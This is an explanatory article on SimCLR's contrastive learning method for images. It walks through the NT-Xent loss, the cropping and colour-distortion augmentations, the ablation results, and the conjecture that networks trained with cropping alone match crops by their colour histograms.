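# Random cropping, colour distortion and the colour-histogram shortcut in SimCLR

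## What does SimCLR train a network to do?

SimCLR is a method for training an image-recognition network on unlabelled photographs. Ting Chen, Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi and Geoffrey Hinton of Google Research published it in 2020. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, and the network learns to identify which copies come from the same photograph. When the copies differed only by random cropping, the network did this almost perfectly but learned little that helps to recognise the objects in the pictures. The team conjectured that it was matching the crops by their colours.

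SimCLR trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. A much simpler program can later use the representation to work out what the image shows. Encoders are usually trained on images that people have labelled with the right answers. SimCLR avoids the need for these labels by self-supervised learning, which Chen and Hinton (2020), in *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, describe as making surrogate labels from the unlabelled data itself. In SimCLR, the surrogate label for one copy of an image is the other copy of the same image.

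### One training step

A step starts with a batch of $N$ photographs, picked at random. SimCLR's default is 4,096.

The program makes two copies of each photograph and alters each copy independently by cropping it, changing its colours and sometimes blurring it. These alterations are called augmentations, and the altered copies are called views, so a batch of $N$ photographs produces $2N$ views. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair. The $2N-2$ views of other photographs are negatives for both views in that pair. The program does not use labels, so views of two different dog photographs count as negatives of each other, just as views of a dog and a chair do.

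Each view $x_i$ then goes through the encoder $f$, which gives the representation $h_i = f(x_i)$. In the standard set-up, the encoder is a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and $h_i$ has 2,048 numbers. A second, much smaller network, the projection head $g$, turns $h_i$ into a list of 128 numbers, $z_i = g(h_i)$. All the views pass through the same encoder and head.

Next the program compares every $z$ with every other $z$ and computes a penalty, the contrastive loss, which is low when each view lies closer to its partner than to its negatives. It then slightly adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the loss, and draws the next batch. For their best results, the SimCLR team made 1,000 passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, without using the class labels.

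### The contrastive loss

For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$ is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The index $k$ runs over all the views in the batch except $i$, so the sum includes the partner as well as the negatives. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. The program averages $\ell$ over all $2N$ views, so each positive pair counts twice, once with each view as $i$.

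In effect, the network has to pick a view's partner from $2N-1$ options, and the fraction is the probability it gives to the right one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy penalty, which grows as this probability falls. The SimCLR team named it NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy. Nearly the same loss appears under other names in other papers. *Understand and Improve Contrastive Learning Methods for Visual Representation* (2021), a review, lists NCE and InfoNCE as losses of the same form with small variations, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes SimCLR's loss for a pair as the average of two InfoNCE terms, with the two views swapping roles.

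Take a toy batch of four photographs. That makes eight views, and each view has seven candidates, one partner and six negatives. If the network has learned nothing and all the similarities are equal, the partner gets a probability of 1/7 and the loss is $\ln 7$, about 1.95. Now suppose training has brought the partner to a similarity of 0.9 and left all six negatives at 0.1, with a temperature of 0.1. Then

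$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + 6e^{1}} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{16.3}{8103}\right) \approx 0.002$$

and the question is as good as solved. Changing one thing at a time gives a feel for the formula:

| Views in batch | Temperature | Partner's similarity | Negatives' similarities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | six at 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9 | six at 0.1 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | five at 0.1, one at 0.8 | 0.31 |
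| 8,192 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8,190 at 0.1 | 1.32 |

A low temperature magnifies differences in similarity, so training concentrates on the negatives most similar to the given view. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss pushes against a negative with similarity 0.8 about 1,100 times as hard as against one with similarity 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it pushes only about twice as hard.

A bigger batch makes the task harder. With 8,190 negatives, the same similarities that solved the toy problem give a loss of 1.32, while pure guessing would give 9.01. After 100 passes over ImageNet, increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 photographs raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder from 57.5% to 64.6%. With a different rule for scaling the learning rate, the same increase raised accuracy only from 62.8% to 64.5%, so much of the apparent benefit of the bigger batch had to do with the learning rate.

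The formula uses only similarities, not what they are based on, so a network gets the same credit for recognising the same spaniel in both views as for recognising the same patch of green. The augmentations therefore have to make the task worthwhile. Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *SelfAugment*, a paper on choosing augmentations automatically, note that altering the images so weakly that the two views stay nearly alike is a trivial way to make pairs easy to distinguish. Alterations that are too severe destroy the content along with clues like the patch of green.

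### Why the last part of the network gets thrown away

The loss is computed directly from $z$ alone, the output of the projection head. Yet after training, SimCLR's users discard the head and keep the encoder, whose output is $h$. Chen and Hinton say this somewhat surprised them. They found that training with a nonlinear head improved a classifier's performance on $h$ by more than 10%, and that classifiers did better on $h$ than on $z$.

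"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" conjectures that the loss trains the final layer to ignore whatever differs between two views of the same image. With SimCLR's augmentations, that includes colour, which may be useful for later tasks such as telling flowers apart. The projection head would discard most of this information, so the layer before it can keep more of it.

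Later theory gives some support to the general idea. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, analysed linear networks and found that training makes features more and more unequal in strength from one layer to the next, so that an earlier layer keeps a more even mix. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, used information theory instead. Write $Y$ for the class label, $H$ for entropy (uncertainty) and $I$ for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. They prove that

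$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;z) + H(h) - I(h;z)$$

The last two terms are the information in $h$ that the head has dropped on the way to $z$. If the head dropped nothing, $h$ could contain no more information about the label than $z$ does. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that $h$ may contain more information about the label, but only experiments can show whether it does. Ouyang and colleagues trained SimCLR with various heads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny labelled images, and found that their estimates of the bounds correlated strongly with the encoders' accuracy.

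### The augmentation recipe

The exact recipe matters for everything that follows, because the whole dispute is about which clues survive it. *data_util.py* (2020), the image-processing file in SimCLR's released code, does the following to each view of an ImageNet photograph, with fresh random numbers every time:

1. Cut out a rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, with a ratio of width to height between 3/4 and 4/3, and resize it to a fixed size (normally 224 by 224 pixels).
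2. Mirror it left to right, half the time.
3. With probability 0.8, jitter the colours: change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, in random order.
4. With probability 0.2, convert the result to greyscale.
5. With probability 0.5, apply a Gaussian blur whose width is between 0.1 and 2 pixels.

The SimCLR team call steps 3 and 4 together colour distortion. A single strength setting scales the jitter. At strength 1, the program multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8, and draws factors for contrast and saturation from the same range. (The team's published pseudo-code adds a random amount to the brightness instead.) The hue setting is 0.2, which means a shift anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2, according to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.image.random_hue*, the function that applies the shift. The unit is one full turn of the colour wheel, so the largest shift is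 72 degrees, which moves a pure red past yellow in one direction or past magenta in the other.

A view keeps its original colours only if the program applies neither the jitter nor the greyscale conversion, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Both views of a pair keep their original colours about 2.6% of the time, so the program changes the colours of at least one view in roughly 39 pairs out of 40. It draws the changes separately for each view, so the two views seldom get the same changes.

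The blur has a small effect, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.2% to 64.5% in training runs of 100 passes over the data. For the small images of CIFAR-10, the team left out the blur and halved the strength of the colour jitter.

### Linear evaluation

The contrastive loss doesn't measure whether the encoder has learned anything useful, for the reason just given. The standard test is linear evaluation. Researchers freeze the encoder's weights and train a linear classifier on its output, using labelled images. The score is the share of unseen test images for which the classifier's top prediction is correct.

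The classifier is deliberately weak. For each class, it can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it chooses the class with the largest sum. If this is enough to tell spaniels from teapots, the encoder's representations must already largely separate the two. Only the classifier is trained on labels. The SimCLR team got similar accuracy when they trained the classifier alongside the encoder but blocked label information from reaching the encoder.

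Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. Of the ImageNet tests they tried, linear evaluation was on average the best predictor of how the models ranked on the other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Labelling each image by its nearest neighbours was almost as good, at 0.84. For users who plan to retrain the whole network on new data, retraining on a tenth of the ImageNet labels was a better predictor. Linear evaluation therefore seems a reasonable measure of how good a frozen encoder is for classification, which is mostly how the experiments on cropping and colour use it. But it tests only for object classes, so an encoder could score badly and still be very good at representing colours, for example.

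Labels also influence SimCLR indirectly, through the choice of augmentations. Reed and colleagues point out that researchers had been using supervised scores of this kind to decide which augmentations to train with, even though the training itself uses no labels. In place of the labelled test, they froze the network and trained a linear layer to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image, which needs no human labels. Across hundreds of augmentation policies, the rotation score had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the supervised scores, and the policies they chose automatically performed about as well as ones that other researchers had found with labels. The dependence on labels looks avoidable, but the SimCLR team developed its recipe through experiments that it judged by labelled accuracy.

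### SimCLR in 2020

SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the previous best self-supervised method, CPC v2. Chen and Hinton presented SimCLR's result as a match for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with all the labels. The two were roughly equal, but SimCLR needed a network four times as wide. With a ResNet-50 of standard width, it reached 69.3%, while the team's own label-trained version reached 76.3%. The label-trained features also did better in linear evaluation on all twelve other datasets the team tried. SimCLR's advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. After further training with 1% of the ImageNet labels, the wide network classified 63.0% of test images correctly, compared with 52.7% for CPC v2.

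Later methods have far exceeded these scores. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.4% on ImageNet for a linear classifier on a frozen encoder that has seven billion parameters and was also trained without labels.

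## What happened when SimCLR's distortions were tested one and two at a time?

SimCLR combines several augmentations, so the finished network's accuracy doesn't show which of them matter. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) therefore trained the network repeatedly with only one or two augmentations at a time. Cropping combined with colour distortion reached 56.3% accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet, about ten points above the next-best pair. Cropping alone reached 33.1% and colour distortion alone 18.8%.

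### How the test worked

The team tried seven augmentations:

- crop: cut out a random rectangle, resize it and sometimes mirror it
- cutout: blank out a patch of the picture
- colour: the colour distortion described above
- Sobel: a filter that replaces the picture with a map of its edges
- noise: add a random amount to each pixel
- blur: smooth the picture
- rotation: turn it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees

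*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* tested seven distortions alone and in every ordered pair, for a total of 49 conditions. Each condition had its own ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and scored by linear evaluation. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

One difficulty was that ImageNet's photographs come in different sizes, so the program always crops and resizes them before training. Normally it draws a separate crop for each view. A test of blur alone would then really be a test of cropping plus blur. The team got round this by cropping and resizing first, and then applying the augmentations under test to only one of the two branches, the routes by which the two views reach the encoder. The other branch received the picture as it was. In the blur test, for example, the network had to match a picture with a blurred copy of itself. (This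 assumes that both branches started from the same crop. The scores make little sense otherwise, since every condition would then have included cropping and blur could hardly have scored 30 points less than cropping did.)

The team acknowledge that the one-sided design lowers the scores. With cropping and colour distortion on both branches, SimCLR reached 63.2% after 100 passes over the data, about seven points more than in the one-sided test. Part of the drop may arise because the one-sided test cuts the second crop from a picture that the other branch receives whole, so one view always lies inside the other. Ordinary SimCLR also produces pairs of crops that lie side by side, and Chen and Hinton count predicting a neighbouring view among the useful tasks that cropping creates.

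The team expected the one-sided design not to change the effects of individual augmentations much. This seems right for cropping and colour. In a later rerun of SimCLR with both views altered, *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) reports 40.3% for cropping alone and 64.2% with colour distortion added, a gap of 24 points compared with 23 in the one-sided test.

Cutout is more doubtful. De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, trained BYOL, a related method that uses no negatives, with cutout as the only augmentation. Masking part of one view gave 46.8%, and masking part of both gave 3.4%. BYOL's two branches have different roles, unlike SimCLR's, so the result may not transfer. Still, changing only one side can clearly matter a great deal. *On the Importance of Asymmetry for Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) examines six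 design changes in networks with separate source and target encoders, and each worked best when applied to only one encoder.

### The scores

The table's rows show the first augmentation and its columns show the second. Where the two are the same, the figure is for that augmentation alone. All figures are percentages of ImageNet test images classified correctly.

| First / second | Crop | Cutout | Colour | Sobel | Noise | Blur | Rotation |
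|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 33.1 | 33.9 | 56.3 | 46.0 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
| Cutout | 32.2 | 25.6 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Colour | 55.8 | 35.5 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Sobel | 46.2 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Noise | 38.8 | 25.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Blur | 35.1 | 25.2 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Rotation | 30.0 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

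The order of the two distortions hardly matters. Colour followed by crop scores 55.8%, half a point less than crop followed by colour. Of the 21 possible pairs, only colour and noise has scores that differ by more than two points between the two orders. The figure has no error bars, but two of the pairs give an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Turning a picture by a right angle and then recolouring it gives the same result as recolouring it first, so the two cells for that pair are in effect the same experiment run twice. They came out at 20.8% and 20.7%. Blur and rotation are also interchangeable, and came out at 6.7% and 6.5%. If these are typical, chance differences between runs are a few tenths of a point, and the 23 points that colour distortion adds to cropping are not due to chance.

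How well an augmentation works alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to cropping. Cutout is the second best alone but adds only 0.8 points, presumably because cutout and cropping both hide part of the picture. Sobel filtering is nearly useless alone but adds 12.9 points. Noise adds 6.8 and blur 1.9.

This ranking is about what one would expect if the network had been matching crops by their colours. Colour distortion changes the colours most directly, Sobel filtering replaces them with edges, and noise alters the value of every pixel. Blur only averages neighbouring pixels, which often have similar colours. Cutout removes some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, and rotation only moves pixels around. The column for cutout shows a similar pattern. Cutout alone scores 25.6%, rising to 35.5% when colour distortion comes first and 40.6% when Sobel filtering does, but applying blur first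 brings no improvement. The pattern is suggestive, but it covers only a few augmentations, each of which changes more than colour.

Adding rotation to cropping lowers the score by 2.9 points, so adding augmentations doesn't always help. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports a similar effect in MoCo, another contrastive method. Adding rotation lowered accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 81.0% to 79.4%. Accuracy at using the representation to tell which way a picture had been turned fell further, from 61.1% to 43.3%. A network that learns to match upright and upside-down copies tends to lose information about which way up things are, which is somewhat useful for most photographed objects.

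### Why cropping and colour distortion need each other

When only the colours differ, every edge is in the same place in both views. A boundary between light and dark that runs diagonally through the top left corner of one view usually does so in the other too, whatever the colours on either side. The network can match the views by comparing these layouts point by point, without picking out any object. Torralba and Weiss (2026) point out in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* that one can even construct a suitable description by hand, by converting the picture to grey and evening out the local contrast. Colour jitter doesn't change this description, but the description isn't particularly useful for recognising objects.

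Cropping disrupts this kind of matching because it moves and resizes the edges. That may be why cropping alone does better than colour distortion alone (33.1% versus 18.8%). But cropping leaves the colours intact. When both augmentations are used, neither layout nor colour reliably matches two views of a photograph, so the network has to use something else the views share.

The table also fits this account because no two of the augmentations that hide no part of the picture (colour, Sobel, noise, blur and rotation) get above 21.0% together. The best pair without cropping is Sobel filtering and cutout, which reaches 40.6%, but cutout hides part of the picture. De Plaen and colleagues found much the same with BYOL. When they removed cropping from its full recipe but kept mirroring, colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation (which inverts bright pixels), accuracy fell from 70.7% to 33.8%.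 Cropping alone reached 55.3%. Colour distortion therefore supplements cropping but cannot replace it.

Chen and colleagues report that the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly with any single augmentation. Combining augmentations made the matching task harder but improved the representations, probably because an easy matching task can be solved without learning much about what is in the picture.

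Torralba and Weiss prove this for a simplified case. They consider three mild alterations: a crop that wraps round at the edges, so that it only shifts the picture; a change of brightness and contrast; and a blur that removes detail finer than some limit. Any picture $x$ is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Write $|x^F[k]|^2$ for the strength of wave $k$ in the picture and $g(k)$ for its average strength over the whole dataset. Now choose some waves coarse enough to survive the blur, and describe each picture by the list of numbers

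$$y_k(x) = \frac{|x^F[k]|^2}{g(k)}$$

rescaled to length 1. Shifting a picture moves its waves but leaves their strengths as they were. A change of brightness affects only the constant part, which the list leaves out. A change of contrast multiplies all the strengths by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The two views of a photograph therefore get identical lists. Dividing by $g(k)$ also spreads different photographs evenly in all directions, which is the other thing that a contrastive loss rewards.

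This representation achieves the lowest loss possible for its size, given a close relative of the InfoNCE loss and large images whose statistics are the same in every part of the frame. A network with a single hidden layer can compute it. The proof works for any choice of waves, so there is no reason to expect the resulting features to help with recognition. Torralba and Weiss conclude that useful features require harder augmentations. Their wrap-around crop is much gentler than SimCLR's, which discards part of the picture and enlarges the rest, so the theorem doesn't explain the score of 33.1%. It does prove that a network can match pairs as well as possible while learning almost nothing useful.

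### Turning the colour distortion up and down

A second experiment varied the strength of the colour distortion, this time applied to both views and always combined with cropping. For comparison, the SimCLR team trained supervised networks on images altered in the same ways.

| Augmentation, in addition to cropping | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion, strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
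| Colour distortion, strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Colour distortion, strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Colour distortion, strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Colour distortion, strength 1, plus blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

At strength 1/8, the jitter only multiplies the contrast by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and shifts the hue by at most 9 degrees. SimCLR already scores 59.6% with this slight jitter, and full strength adds only another 3.6 points. That is far less than the 23 points in the first experiment, but the strength setting scales only the jitter. The program converts views to grey equally often at every strength, so about 32% of pairs consist of one grey view and one that may still have colours. The table therefore has no row without colour distortion. Greyscale conversion alone can provide much of the benefit. In the rerun that *Bootstrap your own latent* reports,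 SimCLR scored 63.7% without the jitter but only 45.7% when the greyscale conversion was removed too.

The supervised column goes the other way, from 77.0% down to 75.7%. This drop depends on how long the networks train. Those in the table had 90 passes over the data. In separate runs with 500 passes, accuracy was 76.2% with cropping alone, 76.5% with colour distortion added and 76.7% with blur as well. Strong colour distortion therefore mostly slows the training of a supervised ResNet-50 and brings little or no benefit in the end.

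AutoAugment is a set of augmentations that other researchers found by automatically searching for those that raised supervised accuracy. It gave the best supervised score in the table, but for SimCLR it was only about as good as cropping with quarter-strength colour distortion, and two points worse than cropping with full-strength distortion.

Augmentations serve different purposes in supervised learning and in SimCLR. A supervised network that relies on colour alone makes many mistakes, because a black spaniel and a brown one have the same label while a brown spaniel and a brown teapot have different labels. Training on labels therefore already discourages the shortcut, and distorting the colours mainly removes a clue that is sometimes helpful, as with oranges or flamingos. SimCLR has no labels, so only the augmentations can discourage the shortcut.

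Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, put this in terms of information. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two views, $x$ the original picture and $y$ its label. Their principle is to make $I(v_1;v_2)$, the information that the views share, as small as possible while keeping

$$I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

so that each view still contains everything the picture reveals about its label. Ideally, the views then have nothing in common except what identifies the class. If they share more than that, the network may learn irrelevant things. If they share less, it misses relevant ones.

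Too much colour distortion lowers accuracy, as this view predicts. Tian and colleagues varied the strength of the jitter from 0.125 to 2.5 in MoCo, training on ImageNet for 100 passes. Accuracy peaked at about 1.0, which is SimCLR's setting, and then fell. For cropping, accuracy was highest when the smallest crops allowed were 20% of the picture's area. SimCLR's minimum of 8% could lower accuracy by more than a percentage point.

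A more recent theory derives a similar trade-off without assuming that the views keep all the information about the label. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove an upper bound on the loss of a simple classifier that uses the encoder's output:

$$R_{\text{class}} \le \frac{1}{1-p}\left(R_{\text{contrast}} - pC + D_{\text{class}} + 5D_{\text{image}}\right)$$

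Here $R_{\text{contrast}}$ is the average contrastive loss, $p$ is the probability that at least one negative belongs to the same class as the view in question, and $C$ depends on how many such negatives there are. The augmentations enter directly through the last two terms, $D_{\text{class}}$ and $D_{\text{image}}$. $D_{\text{class}}$ is the average distance, in the representation, between a view of one picture and the nearest view of another picture of the same class. $D_{\text{image}}$ is the greatest distance between two views of the same picture, averaged over pictures.

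Stronger colour distortion reduces $D_{\text{class}}$, since a black dog and a brown dog are more likely to look alike after it. It also increases $D_{\text{image}}$, since the views of a single dog become more varied. The sum of the two is smallest at some intermediate strength. But a small upper bound doesn't guarantee a small loss, so finding the best strength still takes experiments like Tian's.

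### How far the results carry

All the SimCLR figures in both tables come from a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes over ImageNet, a tenth of the training that the team used for its best results. The team chose shorter runs to compare many settings, and notes that accuracy was still rising after 100 passes. It also tested larger combinations of augmentations. Removing random mirroring from the full recipe lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding Sobel filtering, motion blur and two further colour operations to the full recipe raised the final accuracy of the standard-width network from 69.3% to 70.0%.

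The benefit of very strong colour distortion may also depend on the rest of the method. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) added SimCLR's nonlinear projection head and blur to MoCo, with good results. SimCLR's stronger colour distortion brought diminishing gains, because their version of MoCo was already more accurate. They also found that a higher score in linear evaluation doesn't always mean better performance on other tasks. One of their networks scored 66.2% on ImageNet and another 63.4%, but the second was a slightly better starting point for a program that locates objects in photographs. Both of SimCLR's tables measure only how well a network names objects, and an augmentation that helps with that may help less with other tasks.

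Augmentations rank differently on other kinds of image. *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays* (van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the one-sided test of single augmentations and pairs on chest X-rays, using SimSiam, another method without negatives. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen image with a given condition above one without it. Cropping with changes of brightness and contrast was again the best pair, at 0.760. But cropping did well with any partner, unlike on ImageNet, perhaps partly because X-rays have no hues to match. Even training with no augmentation gave 0.668. The one-sided design again affected the results, as the best crops covered 20–50% of the image when only one branch received them and 30–90% when both did.

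*Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (2021) reports that the combination of distortions SimCLR used on ImageNet was not the best choice for microscope images of tissue. Blur made almost no difference. Varying the scale of the crops helped substantially with breast tissue but not with skin. In *Stronger is not better*, Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025) found that the usual strong combinations don't always help for outlining structures in medical images. The success of cropping plus colour distortion depends partly on ImageNet, where changing the lighting rarely changes an image's correct label.

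The most important gap is that Chen and colleagues measured how useful the representations were but did not directly test which clues the network used to match its views. Colour distortion might help by removing an easy way to match views, as they conjectured. It might also help by teaching the network to disregard colour, which varies a good deal within many of ImageNet's classes, whether or not the network had relied on colour before. Either effect would produce a large gain from adding colour distortion to cropping. Their evidence for the first possibility was a comparison of colour histograms for several crops of two photographs.

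## How can colour alone match two crops of one photograph?

Crops of the same photograph usually contain similar colours in similar amounts, while crops of different photographs usually don't. A network could therefore match crops by comparing amounts of colour, without working out what they show. Chen and colleagues conjectured that SimCLR does this when cropping is the only augmentation. The idea is plausible and fits their accuracy scores fairly well, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often colour histograms alone would pick the right match.

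### An invented example

A colour histogram records how many pixels in a picture have each colour but not where they are, so shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. Suppose a batch contains only two photographs, a beach and a forest, and the program takes two crops of each. The histograms below show the percentage of pixels in each of five colours. The numbers are invented.

| Crop | Blue | Yellow | Green | Brown | Purple | Distance from beach crop A |
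|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach A | 55 | 35 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Beach B | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Forest A | 10 | 5 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Forest B | 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Beach B after a hue shift | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 90 |

The distance between two histograms $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

where $c$ runs over the colours. It is the share of pixels in one crop that would have to change colour to give it the other crop's histogram. One minus this distance is the overlap of the two histograms. *Deep Learning for Single-View Instance Recognition* (2015), a paper on recognising an object from a single training picture, reports that overlap worked better than three other ways of comparing colour histograms.

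Choosing the nearest candidate by colour pairs the crops correctly without identifying sand, water or a tree. Beach crop A has three candidates for its partner. Beach crop B, the correct one, is nearest at distance 10, while the forest crops are at 75 and 80. The two forest crops are 15 apart and at least 75 from either beach crop, so they are also matched correctly.

A network could achieve a very low contrastive loss this way. Suppose it output the five percentages as $z$. The two beach crops would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while beach crop A would have similarities of 0.27 and 0.21 with the forest crops. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss for beach crop A would be about 0.001, compared with 1.10 for assigning equal probability to the three candidates.

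Now suppose the program shifts the hues of beach crop B by 60 degrees, which is within SimCLR's limit of 72. Yellow turns green, and blue turns magenta, which the table counts as purple. The few green pixels turn cyan, which counts as blue, and the brown ones turn a dark yellowish green. The distance between the beach crops rises from 10 to 90, so both forest crops are now closer to beach crop A than beach crop B is. The loss for beach crop A rises to 2.07, which is worse than guessing. To lower it, the network has to use something the hue shift doesn't change, such as the texture of the waves.

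Matching is much harder in a real batch. With SimCLR's default batch size, each view has 8,191 candidates, and some may well be other beaches. Picking out one of 8,191 takes about 13 bits. A histogram with hundreds of bins can hold far more than that, but only the information that stays the same from crop to crop helps. Crops can also cover as little as 8% of the photograph. If one crop contains only sky and the other only sand, their histograms have nothing in common. Matching by histogram must therefore fail for some pairs, and it isn't obvious how many.

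### What Chen and colleagues showed

The SimCLR paper supports the conjecture with a figure showing histograms for several crops of two photographs, with and without colour distortion. Without distortion, crops of the same photograph have similar histograms, and the histograms differ visibly between the two photographs. Distortion makes the histograms differ between crops of the same photograph too. Chen and colleagues concluded that colour histograms are enough to tell images apart and that networks "may exploit this shortcut".

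These are strictly histograms of intensity, which pool the values of the red, green and blue channels. A pure red picture and a pure green one would have identical histograms, because in both a third of the values are at the maximum and the rest are zero. The network receives the three channels separately, so it has more colour information than the figure shows.

The conjecture is that crops of one photograph share their colours, that different photographs have different colours, and that the trained network uses this to match its views. The figure illustrates the first two claims with two examples from a dataset of 1.3 million, but it doesn't show what any trained network does.

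The claims about photographs were not very controversial. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) had considered training a network to tell real pictures from ones with a patch swapped for one from elsewhere in the dataset. They rejected this task as trivial because colour statistics and lighting would be enough to solve it. Instead, they took both patches from the same photograph, so that the colours would match regardless of the right answer. SimCLR with cropping alone resembles the task they rejected. But they too relied on judgement and gave no measurements.

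Later papers tend to drop the word "may". *Bootstrap your own latent* credits SimCLR with showing that crops of the same image mostly share their histograms, and infers that a network can mostly solve the cropping task with histograms alone. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) says that for most methods, augmentations prevent collapse on trivial solutions such as the colour histogram. Neither statement comes with a new test of how SimCLR matches crops.

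A basic test would take little compute. One could take two crops of each of 4,096 photographs, compute each crop's colour histogram, find the nearest of the other 8,191 histograms and report how often it comes from the same photograph. In robotics, *Semantically Grounded Object Matching for Robust Robotic Scene Rearrangement* (2021) uses the similarity of colour histograms as its simplest baseline for matching objects in one scene with objects in another. Its crops were cut around particular objects, though, so its results would be a poor guide to random crops of photographs.

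If histograms matched nearly every pair, that would show that the shortcut is available, but not that a network uses it. To test this, one could train SimCLR with cropping alone, then recolour some of the crops and see whether the network matches them by content or by colour.

### What the accuracy scores add

Without such a test, the best evidence in the SimCLR paper is indirect. The augmentations that disturb colours most also helped most when combined with cropping, while rotation, which leaves the histogram unchanged, did not help. But the histogram explanation accounts for scores that were already known, and the experiment did not test it as a prediction.

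Sobel filtering fits this explanation less well than it first appears to. An edge map has no colours to compare with the other view's, so it should block the shortcut at least as thoroughly as colour distortion, which leaves some colour information in place. Yet Sobel filtering raised accuracy only a little over half as much. Matching photographs to edge maps may have its own drawbacks, since the same encoder has to handle two very different kinds of picture. Or colour distortion may do something useful besides blocking the shortcut.

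In the rerun of SimCLR in *Bootstrap your own latent*, greyscale conversion without the jitter recovered 18 of the 22 points lost by removing all colour distortion. Converting a view to grey discards its hues but keeps its pattern of light and dark, so a network trained without jitter could still match a grey view to a coloured one by their distributions of brightness. If the shortcut explanation is right, the size of the recovery suggests that hue and saturation were the main problem, more than the overall intensities shown in the SimCLR team's figure.

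Colour distortion might help even if the network had never matched crops by colour. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) argues that strong augmentations make views of different pictures from the same class overlap, so when the network learns to put the views of each picture close together, it indirectly brings the pictures of that class together too.

Cui and colleagues worked through a version of this idea pixel by pixel. They treat a picture as a set of areas, such as the windscreen and wheels of a car, each with its own typical colours. They then compare a crop that shows only part of a wheel with the most similar view that can be made from a picture of another car. With cropping alone, the average difference between the two has an upper limit of $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the colours within an area vary. Also rescaling the brightness of each colour channel reduces the limit to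 $\sigma$, because rescaling can bring the second wheel's colours to the typical value.

If the crop covers several areas, recolouring can correct only the largest one, and the remaining mismatch depends on how the areas are laid out. Cui and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why colour distortion does so badly without cropping. Halving the limit overstates the effect, because their calculation chooses a separate brightness factor for each pixel, whereas the distortion they define applies one factor per channel to the whole crop. The direction of the effect should still be right, because having more views to choose from can only bring the closest ones closer.

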